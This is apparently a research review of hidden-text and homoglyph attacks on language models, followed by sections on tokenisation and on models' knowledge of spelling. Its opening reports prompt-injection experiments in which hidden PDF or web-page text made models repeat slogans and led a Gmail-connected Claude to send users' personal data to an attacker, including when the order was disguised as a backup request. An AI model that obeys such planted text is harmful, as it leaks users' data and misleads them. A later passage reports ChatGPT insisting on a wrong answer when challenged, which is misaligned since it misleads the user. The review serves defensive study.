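Instructions worked more often in PDFs than in web pages. Slogans came through in 70% of tests with PDFs and 47% with web pages, while political views came through in 63% and 20%. Repeating the instruction raised the success rate from 10% for a single copy to as much as 50%. Instructions near the top of a document tended to work better than those near the bottom. For slogans, the success rates were 40% and 20%. The figures for position are all multiples of 10%, so each may rest on as few as ten tests.

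GPT-4.1 had the highest success rates of the six models, at 77% for slogans and 80% for political views. The older Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had lower rates of 50% and 39%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that more advanced models may be more vulnerable. But these models come from two companies, whose services may extract text differently, and Liu and Ming's results show how much extraction can matter. A success also requires the model to receive the instruction and obey it, so a lower rate could mean that a model read the instruction correctly but did not follow it.

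Xiong and colleagues also tested whether hidden text could make Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with access to a user's Gmail account, send personal data from the chat to an attacker. They ran 60 tests for each condition. A direct order succeeded in 50% of tests for names, 43% for phone numbers and none for credit card numbers. When the order was worded as a routine request, such as a request for a backup, the rates rose to 92%, 90% and 30%.

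Their statistical analysis supports only part of this pattern. Each step up in data sensitivity, from low to medium to high, cut the odds of success by about three quarters. The difference between direct and disguised orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.76), despite the large gap in raw rates.

When Claude refused, it often explained that it could not send a social security number for privacy reasons, and it addressed the refusal to the user as though the user had made the request. It objected to what the instruction asked for but showed no sign of detecting that the instruction was invisible on the page. It could hardly have detected this from the text layer alone, because the stored characters were ordinary.

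### Missing, unsought and unused evidence

None of these experiments measures how well a model knows the letters of a word. A model that could spell every word perfectly would still report Delaware if it received only "Delaware". The cipher result even suggests that ChatGPT 5.5 can handle individual letters well, since it worked out which letter each unfamiliar code stood for. Tritium says that replacement fooled "even the best" systems.

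Liu and Ming's comparisons support the same reading. The number of failures stayed the same when they changed the model within Anthropic's interface, but changed greatly when they changed the route or the length of the PDF. If poor knowledge of letters were the cause, a longer document should not have taken Gemini 3 from no failures to 21. The comparison between routes is not perfectly controlled, because a company may change other things between its web chat and its programming interface. The jump between 80 and 120 pages is harder to attribute to such differences, because it occurred within one product.

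LayerX's assistants could not display the page, so most of the evidence of a mismatch was unavailable to them. Agents in the Noroboto tests, however, could display a document, and did so when the whole text was garbled. In the "Delaware" case, they could have found the mismatch the same way but did not display the document. Instructing such agents to check names and amounts against the displayed page might help.

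The results from the PDF services are harder to explain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say in their documentation that they supply page images along with the extracted text. If they did so in Liu and Ming's tests, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 received both the displayed and stored versions without having to search for them, and still answered from the stored one. In that case, the models either did not compare the two versions or preferred the text when the two disagreed.

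Liu and Ming attribute the failures mainly to the software that prepares the document. They scored only the models' answers, so their results cannot show what a model did with the page images. To find out, one could send the same PDF and separately ask the model to transcribe the page image, transcribe the extracted text, and list any differences. If a model could do all three but still answered an ordinary question from the stored text, the failure would be that it doesn't compare the two versions unless asked. If it could not transcribe the image, the cause might be the image's resolution or the model's reading of it.

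### Vendor replies and later models

Most companies that received LayerX's report in December 2025 declined to treat the problem as a security flaw. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of the Dia browser replied that it was outside the scope of their reporting programmes. Perplexity called it "a known limitation of large language models" and noted that the user would still have to run the command. Google first gave the report high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the scenario relied too heavily on tricking the user.

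Microsoft accepted the report and asked for the full 90 days before publication. LayerX says Microsoft is the only company to have fully addressed the issue, but LayerX's published tests date from December, so they do not show how well the fix works.

The companies' argument has some force, since harm occurs only if a person follows the instructions. It is weaker when the user has asked the assistant whether those instructions are safe. It also does not apply to contracts and invoices, where a wrong summary can cause harm without anyone running a command.

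Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies they tested, and discussions were continuing when they published in June 2026. Three kinds of hidden text that had worked on GPT-5.4 failed on GPT-5.5: text placed outside the page, text of almost no size and text squashed to zero height. Text replacement and most other kinds of hidden text still worked. The same three kinds had also failed on Azure's GPT-5.4, which suggests that both services had added a filter for text with impossible positions or dimensions. Such a filter cannot catch a false ToUnicode map, because the text that the map replaces has a normal size and position.

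The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026, and later models may handle such documents better. However, the identical results for three Claude models suggest that a new model will make little difference unless the company also changes how it prepares the document or gets the model to compare the text with the page. Tritium's prototype checks the embedded fonts before the model receives anything. It displays each font's letters and digits and uses OCR to check that they match their codes.

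## How a tokeniser encodes altered characters

After a program has extracted and cleaned a text, a tokeniser converts it into the numbers that the model receives. A tokeniser could discard an alteration, but most current ones do not. A Cyrillic letter in an English word changes the numbers and usually makes the sequence longer.

### Learning and applying merges

Byte-level byte-pair encoding begins with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. To add more, a training program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text and joins it into a new token. It repeats this, with the new token included in the count, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 public tokenisers, and those that use byte-pair encoding have between about 32,000 and 255,000 tokens. Common words end up as single tokens,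 while rare words remain split into several.

The program saves the merges in the order it learned them and uses this list to encode new text, without further counting. *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) shows that OpenAI's code cuts the text into approximate words, converts each word into UTF-8 bytes and then applies the merges. According to the documentation for Tiktokenex, another implementation, the program repeatedly joins the adjacent pair with the lowest rank, meaning the one learned earliest, until the list has no merge for any remaining pair.

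Here is a toy list of seven merges. The last one stands for what a tokeniser might learn from Russian text.

| Rank | Pair | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | es |
| 2 | u + m | um |
| 3 | s + um | sum |
| 4 | a + s | as |
| 5 | sum + es | sumes |
| 6 | as + sumes | assumes |
| 7 | byte D0 + byte B0 | Cyrillic "а" |

The next table applies the list to "assumes", first in ordinary letters and then with a Cyrillic "а" at the start. The Cyrillic letter has two bytes, D0 and B0, instead of the single byte 61.

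| Merge | Latin "a" | Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a, s, s, u, m, e, s | D0, B0, s, s, u, m, e, s |
| 1 | a, s, s, u, m, es | D0, B0, s, s, u, m, es |
| 2 | a, s, s, um, es | D0, B0, s, s, um, es |
| 3 | a, s, sum, es | D0, B0, s, sum, es |
| 4 | as, sum, es | Does not apply |
| 5 | as, sumes | D0, B0, s, sumes |
| 6 | assumes | Does not apply |
| 7 | Does not apply | а, s, sumes |

The clean word becomes one token and the altered word becomes three. Merge 4 needs the byte 61, so "as" never forms in the altered word, and without "as" the tokeniser cannot carry out merge 6 either.

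The number of pieces depends on which merges the tokeniser learned. Without merge 7, the two bytes of the Cyrillic letter would remain separate and the altered word would take four tokens. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) explains that tokenisers learn fewer and shorter merges for Cyrillic because most of their training text is English. In its experiments, training tokenisers on a more balanced mixture reduced the number of tokens for Ukrainian text from 2.22 to 1.30 times the English figure. If someone writes a whole word, such as "scope", in Cyrillic look-alikes, the tokeniser may be able to use merges it learned from Russian words, and the word could then have fewer pieces than one that mixes the two alphabets.

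Ordinary misspellings also change how a tokeniser splits a word. Altıntaş and colleagues list how different tokenisers split "doctor" and the typing error "doctro". GPT-4o's tokeniser has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The tokeniser of Comma, an open model, splits "doctor" into "do" and "ctor", and "doctro" into "doc" and "tro", so the error changes the tokens but not their number.

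Invisible characters can split a word before merging starts. GPT-2's tokeniser first cuts text wherever letters meet spaces, digits or punctuation, and it cannot merge across a cut. A zero-width non-joiner inside "liability" causes a cut because it is not a letter. Replacing the "a" with a Cyrillic "а" keeps the word all letters, so it breaks only during merging.

### What tokenisation hides

People often blame tokenisation when a model miscounts the letters in a word, and for ordinary words they are largely right, because a token's number does not show how the token is spelled. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes spelling as invisible to a model with this kind of tokeniser. However, models do learn many spellings in training.

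Tokenisation exposes a Cyrillic "а" to the model. The altered word no longer matches the common token, so in the toy example the model receives "а", "s" and "sumes" instead. This split also reveals part of the spelling, because two of the letters now have their own tokens.

A lossless tokeniser always gives different texts different tokens. But to interpret the difference, a model must have learned in training that a certain token stands for a Cyrillic letter and that this letter looks like a Latin one.

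A copying test by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how well a model can identify characters from their tokens. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, which has an ordinary tokeniser, a list of 12,126 Chinese characters in groups of 20 and asked it to repeat them exactly. In two passes through the list, it got three of 24,252 characters wrong, each time writing a similar or neighbouring character. The test was fairly favourable to the model because its tokeniser rarely splits a Chinese character into bytes. Copying may be less reliable for a rare letter that reaches the model as three separate bytes.

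Swapping one real word for another leaves less evidence in the tokens than a homoglyph does. "Form" and "from" are both common enough to be single tokens in most vocabularies, so typing one for the other replaces one ordinary token with another, and only the meaning reveals the error. A homoglyph produces an unusual sequence of tokens. Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, explain that the texts used to train tokenisers rarely mix alphabets, so altered words tend to split into smaller tokens, to which language models assign lower probabilities.

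Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenisers. When they replaced "week" with another real word, "weak", in "The number of days in a week is", six of the models no longer chose the right answer, although both words had their own tokens. Much larger models would probably handle such an easy question better, but they would have the same information to work from.

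### How much longer an altered text becomes

paultendo, in *The new DDoS*, measured the effect on a whole document. The test used a 95-line consulting contract in three versions: one clean, one with 16 altered words and one in which look-alikes replaced 57% of the lower-case letters.

| Version of the contract | Tokens for GPT-5.2 | Tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 881 | 975 |
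| 16 words altered | 961 | 1,070 |
| 57% of lower-case letters altered | 4,567 | 5,209 |

The 16 altered words added 80 tokens for GPT-5.2, or five per word, and 95 for Claude. The average per word is higher than the two extra tokens in the toy example, partly because paultendo changed several letters in most of the words. In "without", look-alikes replaced five of the seven letters. Many of the replacements were also much rarer than Cyrillic "а", such as a crossed "ŧ" for "t" and, in the heavily altered version, a letter from Deseret, a nineteenth-century alphabet for English, for "b". The Deseret letter takes four bytes in UTF-8, and a tokeniser is unlikely to have learned many merges for it. Sixteen words with one Cyrillic letter each would probably add fewer tokens.

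The heavily altered contract took more than five times as many tokens as the clean one for both models. Companies charge for their models by the token, so processing the altered contract cost proportionally more, and a long document altered this way might exceed the length a model can accept. Both models still interpreted the contract correctly, so the extra tokens show that the alteration reached them but not that it confused them. An unexpectedly high token count can serve as a warning sign of altered text.

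### Which tokenisers normalise their input

A tokeniser that normalises text before splitting it can remove evidence of altered characters. Altıntaş and colleagues list the settings of the 14 tokenisers they compared.

| Unicode normalisation | Tokenisers |
|---|---|
| None | GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3, BLOOM, Comma, mBERT, ByT5, Mistral's Tekken |
| NFC | Qwen 3, Aya |
| NFD, which splits accented letters into a letter and its accent | TokenMonster |
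| NFKC | XGLM |

paultendo adds that GPT-5's tokeniser does not normalise text either, and that Meta chose the same setting for Llama 2. Anthropic has not published details of its tokeniser since Claude 3, but the contract test provides some indirect evidence. If Claude's tokeniser converted look-alikes into Latin letters, the heavily altered contract would have taken about as many tokens as the clean one. The large increase rules out such a conversion for most of the letters in the test, though it does not show whether the tokeniser applies a milder form such as NFC.

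None of these settings changes Cyrillic "а", and even NFKC leaves most unusual Latin letters unchanged. *Data interference* counted 711 characters in Unicode's extended Latin blocks, and NFKC can normalise only 86 of them.

Where NFKC does apply, it makes text easier for a model to interpret, but it also removes the alterations, so the model cannot report them. Altıntaş and colleagues rewrote questions in decorative Unicode characters, such as script, circled or full-width letters. XGLM's accuracy fell by 9% relative to its score on plain text, while the accuracy of the other 13 models fell by 58% to 67%. XGLM did better because its tokeniser converted most of the decorative characters into plain ones.

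Tokenisers can lose characters in other ways. The mBERT and XGLM tokenisers convert or delete zero-width characters, while the other 12 pass them on. The tokeniser of mBERT, a model from 2018, also replaces words it cannot represent with a single marker for unknown text, as it did with the Turkish word "ineğin" ("of the cow"). The marker indicates that something was there but not what it was. Byte-level tokenisers avoid this problem because they can encode any text with the 256 single-byte tokens.

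### Byte-level models

Some models use no merges and process text as bytes. For such a model, "assumes" is a sequence of seven numbers. With a Cyrillic "а" it becomes eight, because D0 and B0 replace 61 and the other six stay the same. The model also receives the spelling of every ordinary word, which would not be visible in a tokeniser's output.

The drawback is that a byte-level sequence is about four times as long as the same text in ordinary tokens. ByT5, an early byte-level model, processes the full sequence. Later designs group the bytes inside the model, so that most of its layers process a shorter sequence. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to choose the groups: MEGABYTE uses a fixed length, SpaceByte cuts at spaces, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) cuts according to how predictable the text is, and H-Net learns where to cut.

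A model can also develop such groups without being designed to. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked a byte-level model to copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In its middle layers, the model drew mainly on a few positions near the ends of words, which apparently held information about the letters before them. When the researchers compressed the text about fourfold in seven of the model's 28 layers, the model's performance on other tasks hardly changed. It had learned something like tokens but still had access to the individual bytes.

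Researchers often use CUTE to test whether using bytes helps a model. In this benchmark, the model must spell words and insert, delete, replace or swap letters and words. The scores below are percentages and are comparable only within a row, because the groups trained and tested their models differently.

| Comparison | With ordinary tokens | With bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 80.8 | 99.9 |
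| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3.8-27B, answering directly | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 89.4 | 91.2 |

Wang and colleagues found the largest advantage for byte-level models. Even the smallest, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.2%, well above the largest model with ordinary tokens. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gap, because a model of that size does far less computation than one with 3 billion parameters, even on a sequence four times as long. However, the byte-level models also had two training aids that the others lacked. When both kinds of model were trained with the same amount of computation, those with ordinary tokens predicted text better.

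Zhang and colleagues deleted all the merges from the tokeniser of a trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, which cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, and then continued the training on bytes. The converted model scored 71.2% at replacing one letter with another, against 37.2% for the original. Most of its overall advantage on CUTE disappeared when both models could reason before answering, which allows a model with ordinary tokens to spell out a word first. The converted model also produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed and lost some information about characters. Its score for choosing a Chinese character with the same pronunciation as another fell from 96.5% to 57.5%.

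Training data can matter more than the switch to bytes. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting the open model Olmo 3 to work on bytes, which raised its CUTE score from 56.9 to 78.6. But the additional training data included exercises modelled on CUTE, and Olmo 3 reached 72.9 when the researchers trained it on the same data with its original tokeniser. The extra training therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the gain. The exercises made up only about 0.04% of the data, and this comparison does not separate their effect from that of the rest of the extra training.

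In other studies, the results depended on the task and the design. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model spelled words correctly 97.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a model with ordinary tokens. The token-based model was better at deciding whether a word contained a given letter, by 66.7% to 59.8%, and did better on every task that involved whole words. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) compared models that processed individual characters in some layers and larger groups in others. Those with more character-level layers generally did better on CUTE, and a model that used bytes throughout led by about 5%. This suggests that designs that group bytes early lose part of the benefit.

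CUTE measures skill with letters, which should help a model find and name a Cyrillic "а", but it does not test homoglyphs. Altıntaş and colleagues replaced letters in English questions with homoglyphs. The accuracy of their ByT5-style model fell by 6%, compared with an average of 11% for all 14 models, while the models with the Phi-3 and XGLM tokenisers lost only 3%. These percentages fit a test of 40 questions, in which the difference between 3% and 6% is a single question. The test also counted only correct answers, so it measured how well the models answered despite the homoglyphs, not whether they could detect them.

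## What models know about the letters inside their tokens

A token's number contains no information about the token's spelling, yet language models can often spell. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, showed four models a few worked examples, such as "hello" followed by "h e l l o", and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Each model had about seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of the tokens correctly, while Amber, the weakest of the four, spelled 58.86%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and made more mistakes on later letters.

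Language models get little direct instruction about which letters their tokens contain. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues, 2025) points out that people almost never write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. The researchers trained small models on artificial tasks such as deleting a given letter from a sentence. The models learned these tasks suddenly and late in training, and even later when the vocabulary was larger.

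To report a Cyrillic "а" in "damages", a model has to connect a token with that letter and know that a Latin "a" belongs there instead. Almost all the research on models' knowledge of spelling uses ordinary words, so it is more relevant to the second ability than to the first.

### How a probe works

For each token it receives, a model looks up a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's embedding. It then passes this list through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the numbers, partly by drawing on the tokens that came before. The last layer's numbers determine which token the model produces next.

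A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on token embeddings. To find out whether embeddings contain information about the letter "e", they train the probe on the embeddings of many tokens, half of which contain an "e", labeled by whether the token contains the letter. They then test the probe on tokens that were not in the training data. If the embeddings contained no information about the letter, the probe would be right about 50% of the time.

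A high score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also succeed through a shortcut. For instance, long tokens contain an "e" more often than short ones, so a probe that detects only length would score above 50%.

### How models learn to spell

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) removed that shortcut by matching the lengths of the tokens with and without each letter. Their probe then scored 84.0% on the embeddings of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 75.5% on those of the smaller GPT-2. Without the matching, the scores were about four points higher.

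To find out how models learn which letters their tokens contain, researchers trained a small model, nanoGPT, on several versions of the same web text. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary item with a random string, always the same one, so "she" might always become "wij". This kept the grammar and the relations between words but broke any link between spelling and meaning. In another version, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which left no words. They also compared byte-pair tokens with a vocabulary of whole words.

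| Training text | Probe accuracy, byte-pair tokens | Probe accuracy, whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each vocabulary item | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The 58.2% figure is surprising because the model learned something about the letters in its tokens even though the text was gibberish. Sato and Sasano trace this to the order of the tokeniser's merges. For example, if the tokeniser joins "b" and "c" early when it splits "abcd", it may produce "a" and "bcd". If it joins "c" and "d" first, it may produce "ab" and "cd". A token that ends in "b" will therefore often come before one that starts with "c" only if the tokeniser joins that pair late or never. The model receives no letters, but it does receive the tokens in an order that depends on the letters at their edges.

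They checked this explanation with a tokeniser whose merges they wrote themselves. On random letters, the probe scored 62.4%. When they swapped each token for a random one of the same length, which destroyed the pattern, the score fell to 50.1%.

English spelling also gives clues to the letters inside a token. Sato and Sasano cut words into pieces of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe did no better than chance on pieces at the start of a word, but it scored 80.3% on later pieces because the preceding piece limits which letters can follow.

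Meaning and grammar also help models learn which letters a token contains. Words that begin with "sl", such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", tend to have related meanings, and endings such as "-ed" and "-ly" have grammatical functions. When the researchers stripped such endings from the training text, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%.

These clues are all indirect, and nanoGPT is tiny by current standards. A large model's training text may also include dictionaries, spelling lessons and word games, which give spellings directly. Sato and Sasano did not rule out that their training text contained some of this material.

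The clues would also be scarce for an altered word. "Damages" appears many times in training, and a model can gather evidence about its letters from each occurrence. The sequence of tokens that results when one "a" is Cyrillic may never have appeared. The model can draw on its knowledge of the separate pieces, and short pieces are easier. Sato and Sasano's probe scored 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on those of seven or more.

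### Letters that appear in later layers

A token's embedding does not encode the token's full spelling. Hiraoka and Inui trained probes to predict the letter at each position of a token from its embedding alone. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes predicted the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The models could still spell those later letters, so they must have got that information from somewhere other than the embedding.

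The researchers then probed the layers while the models were spelling. For the third letter of "token", they gave a model the word and its first two letters and tested whether a probe could predict the "k". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, fell in the middle and then rose sharply at what Hiraoka and Inui call the "breakthrough" layer, which was a little under halfway through LLaMA3-8B. Near the end, the probes were almost always right.

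Part of the probes' success in the last layers is unavoidable, because those layers determine what the model writes next. If it is about to write "k", a probe there should find "k". The incomplete spelling information in the embeddings and the sharp rise in probe accuracy in the middle layers are more informative. Together they suggest that the model assembles much of the spelling when the task calls for it.

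### What changes when someone asks about the letters

When a model is answering a question about spelling, a probe cannot separate what the model had already stored about the word from what it worked out in response to the question. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, designed an experiment in November 2026 to separate the two. They used 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and English words of three to nine letters.

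One prompt had nothing to do with spelling: "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." Another called for a property of the word: "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". The researchers probed the models at the word itself and at the end of the prompt, where a model has to produce its answer. At each position, these models draw only on earlier text, so when they reach "cat" in the neutral sentence, they have received only "The word" before it.

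They also trained simple predictors that had no access to the model, only to facts about the word, such as its length and an unordered list of its letters. Such a predictor can often guess the last letter of an English word, so a probe's score is weak evidence about the model unless it beats the predictor's score.

The table gives average accuracies for the 16 models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

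| Property of the word | Simple predictor | Probe at the word, nothing asked | Probe at the end, nothing asked | Probe at the end, property asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | 96.5% | 89.3% | 99.4% |
| Last letter | 54.7% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 90.3% |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | 60.7% | 52.6% | 72.5% |
| Number of letters | 36.3% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 55.6% |

All 16 models stored information about a word's first, last and most frequent letters at the word itself, although nobody had asked for it. About 70% of this information, measured by how far the probe beat the simple predictor, was already in the embedding. The probe could hardly detect the word's length at the word, but could often detect it at the end of the prompt, once the question had been asked.

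The 70% is a share of what the probe found at the word, not of the full spelling, so it does not necessarily contradict Hiraoka and Inui's finding that embeddings contain little beyond the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui also tested only single tokens, whereas Acharya and colleagues included words that a tokeniser splits. If the last token of a word is "s", naming the word's last letter requires little knowledge of spelling. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their result, because their training and test sets had no words in common but could share tokens.

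Asking the question added information at the end of the prompt, and it added more in larger models. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the advantage of asking grew by 12.6 percentage points for the last letter and 19.2 for the most frequent letter. It also grew for naming the letter at a given place in the word and for naming the letter before a given one. The growth occurred in the second half of the layers, and there was none in the first quarter.

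Larger models did not reliably store more information about a word's letters at the word itself. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the probe found the last letter 85% of the time at the word and 80% at the end of the question, where the model had to answer. In Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was only slightly higher at the word (89%) but much higher at the end of the question (98%).

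Asking about another property of the word was a poor substitute. For the last letter, about 70% of the gain depended on asking for that letter. Asking a different question about the word's letters contributed 8%, and a prompt that merely led up to an answer contributed the remaining 22%. For the most frequent letter, the exact question mattered less, since other questions about letters produced 38% of the gain.

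The researchers also tested whether a question that comes before a word changes how the model encodes the word. It did, but an irrelevant change of wording, from "The word" to "In the word", had about as much effect. This bears on whether a warning at the top of a prompt would make a model encode each later word in more detail. But the result covers only short prompts and questions about ordinary letters, and a warning could still affect how the model uses the information afterwards.

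The experiment does not explain what the late layers do. They may combine information from several tokens of the word, compute something new, or make existing information easier for a simple probe to extract. The researchers also did not alter the information inside a model to see whether its answers changed, so they cannot tell whether the models use it.

### Correct counts and wrong answers

A model can contain the right information and still give the wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues studied this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026), using questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, with the correct answers divided equally between one, two and three.

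The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Most Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost regardless of the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet probes on the word's last token found the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words on which the model then answered incorrectly. At the end of the prompt, probe accuracy fell below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B, the model the researchers examined there.

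Datta and colleagues tracked the answer through the layers with the logit lens, a method that converts the numbers from a middle layer into probabilities for the next token, as though that layer were the last. The wrong answers became more probable mainly at the very end. The final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers conclude that the models compute the correct count early and that their last layers suppress it in favour of a simpler pattern.

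The researchers had chosen examples that the models got wrong, so a wrong answer was bound to lead by the end. The useful finding is that it took the lead late. The claim that the models had a correct count to suppress rests mostly on the probes, which Acharya and colleagues question.

Researchers often check a probe with a control task, in which they give each word a random label. If the probe also learns the random labels, its success on the real ones may reflect its capacity to memorise. Datta and colleagues left this check out. They argue that their probe was of the simplest kind and had nothing to memorise, because none of the test words appeared in training.

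Acharya and colleagues do not think separating the words is enough, and their data show one reason. In their first counting task, longer words tended to have higher counts, because short words have little room for a letter to occur three times. The letter being counted was also a clue, since it was "e" in about half of the items with three occurrences. A predictor with no access to the model got 67.6% of the counts right, and the probes beat it in only two of the 16 models.

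In a rebuilt version of the task, length, the letter asked about and the number of repeated letters were almost no help in predicting the count. The simple predictor's score fell to 40.4%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes beat it in 14 models, by up to 25.9 points. The models therefore contained some information about counts, though less than a score above 80% suggests. The probes also outscored the models' own answers by 10 to 15 points at every size.

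That gap is compatible with a milder version of Datta and colleagues' conclusion, but it could also arise because a probe trains on hundreds of examples while the model gets three. Acharya and colleagues ran no random-label control of their own, so their objection weakens the earlier evidence but doesn't rule out that the late layers suppress correct counts.

The two groups' findings on model size are compatible. Datta and colleagues found that larger models were no better at counting. Acharya and colleagues found a letter signal that grew with size in tasks such as naming the last letter, but in the rebuilt counting task, the gain from asking did not grow significantly with size.

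### Tokens, word length and accuracy

*Character Information in Language Models* and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* use small models and single-token answers. Two benchmarks test a wider range of models, but their findings differ on how much the tokeniser contributes to mistakes.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to count the letters in a word. Without reasoning, they were right for 97.7% of the English words that took one token, but for only 46.2% of those that took six or more. With reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, the figures were 100% and 75%. Many wrong answers were off by one. For example, Google's Gemma4-31B counted 11 letters in the ten-letter word "undeclared", which its tokeniser splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

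A word that takes six tokens is also a long word, so these figures alone cannot show whether the tokens or the length caused the decline. Larni and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokenisers have few merges for random letters, so the random strings averaged 1.9 letters per token, against 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. Since the lengths matched, this suggests that letters are harder to work with when a token contains more of them. It also means that splitting a word into more tokens can help.

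The other benchmark is CharBench (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), which draws on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. Uzan and Pinter tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with various properties of the word. The table gives the average correlations. A negative number means the models did worse as the property increased, and a number near zero means the property made little difference.

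| Task | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token that holds the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | −0.209 | −0.307 | −0.048 | Not applicable |
| Count the different letters | −0.383 | −0.233 | −0.143 | Not applicable |
| Find a letter's first position | −0.185 | −0.306 | 0.000 | −0.230 |
| Find a letter's last position | −0.185 | 0.071 | −0.039 | −0.148 |

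The number of tokens hardly mattered for counting. The length of the word and the correct count predicted accuracy better. The models tended to count too low, which fits the tendency to answer "1" that Datta and colleagues observed. That tendency may also explain why Mistral-7B got 71.65% of CharBench's letter counts right when models of similar size were near chance in Datta and colleagues' test. A letter usually occurs only once in a short word, so answering "1" is often correct unless the researchers balance the answers.

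The tokeniser mattered more for finding a letter's position than for counting letters. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, was less likely to find a letter inside a long token, and no other property was more strongly associated with its mistakes. On average, the models counted a letter correctly 77.34% of the time but found its first position only 43.64% of the time and its last position 32.37%.

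Word length probably explains much of SyntaxBench's steep decline, which helps reconcile these results because CharBench limits words to ten characters. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of the tokeniser's influence, because it rises both when a word is longer and when its tokens are shorter, and these have opposite effects. A better test would compare words of equal length that the same tokeniser splits into different numbers of tokens.

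The finding about position suggests that models should find it easier to locate a homoglyph in a word than an ordinary letter, because a homoglyph usually breaks the word into shorter tokens. This is only an inference, since neither benchmark included homoglyphs.

Models did poorly on SyntaxBench's hardest task, which was to return the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was exactly right 6.75% of the time, and most others were right less than 1% of the time. The task requires counting through about two thousand characters, which is very different from recognising a letter. A model that cannot say that character 1,204 of a contract is Cyrillic might still be able to quote the word that contains it.

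### The "strawberry" question in 2026

In 2024, people widely shared examples of chatbots miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". In an early version of their CharBench paper, Uzan and Pinter (2025) suspected that developers had responded with fixes aimed at this kind of question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now answer the original question correctly, and presents evidence that developers trained them on it. In November 2025, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still gave wrong answers to slight variations of the question. Gemini answered incorrectly when "strawberry" had an extra "r" and the question included a distracting parenthesis.

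If a model has memorised the number of r's in "strawberry" and gives it for "strawberrry", it has answered about the usual word instead of the one it was given. A correct answer for "strawberry" is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a changed letter.

Models' letter-counting mistakes continued to attract attention in 2026. In July, *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new voice model, GPT-Live-1, found two "e"s in "seventeen", which has four. In September, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a video in which ChatGPT miscounted the "e"s in a word and then insisted on its answer. Such clips show that errors still occur but not how often, because people rarely share videos of correct counts. A voice model must also reply quickly, which leaves little time for reasoning.

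As on the CUTE benchmark, reasoning helps because a model can spell the word out and then count the letters. But in tests of six models on "raspberry" and several invented words, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that the models routinely listed the letters correctly in their reasoning and then gave the wrong number.

Reasoning occasionally lowers accuracy. In SyntaxBench, when the prompt contained four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes, which read the same in both directions, with 95.2% accuracy without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

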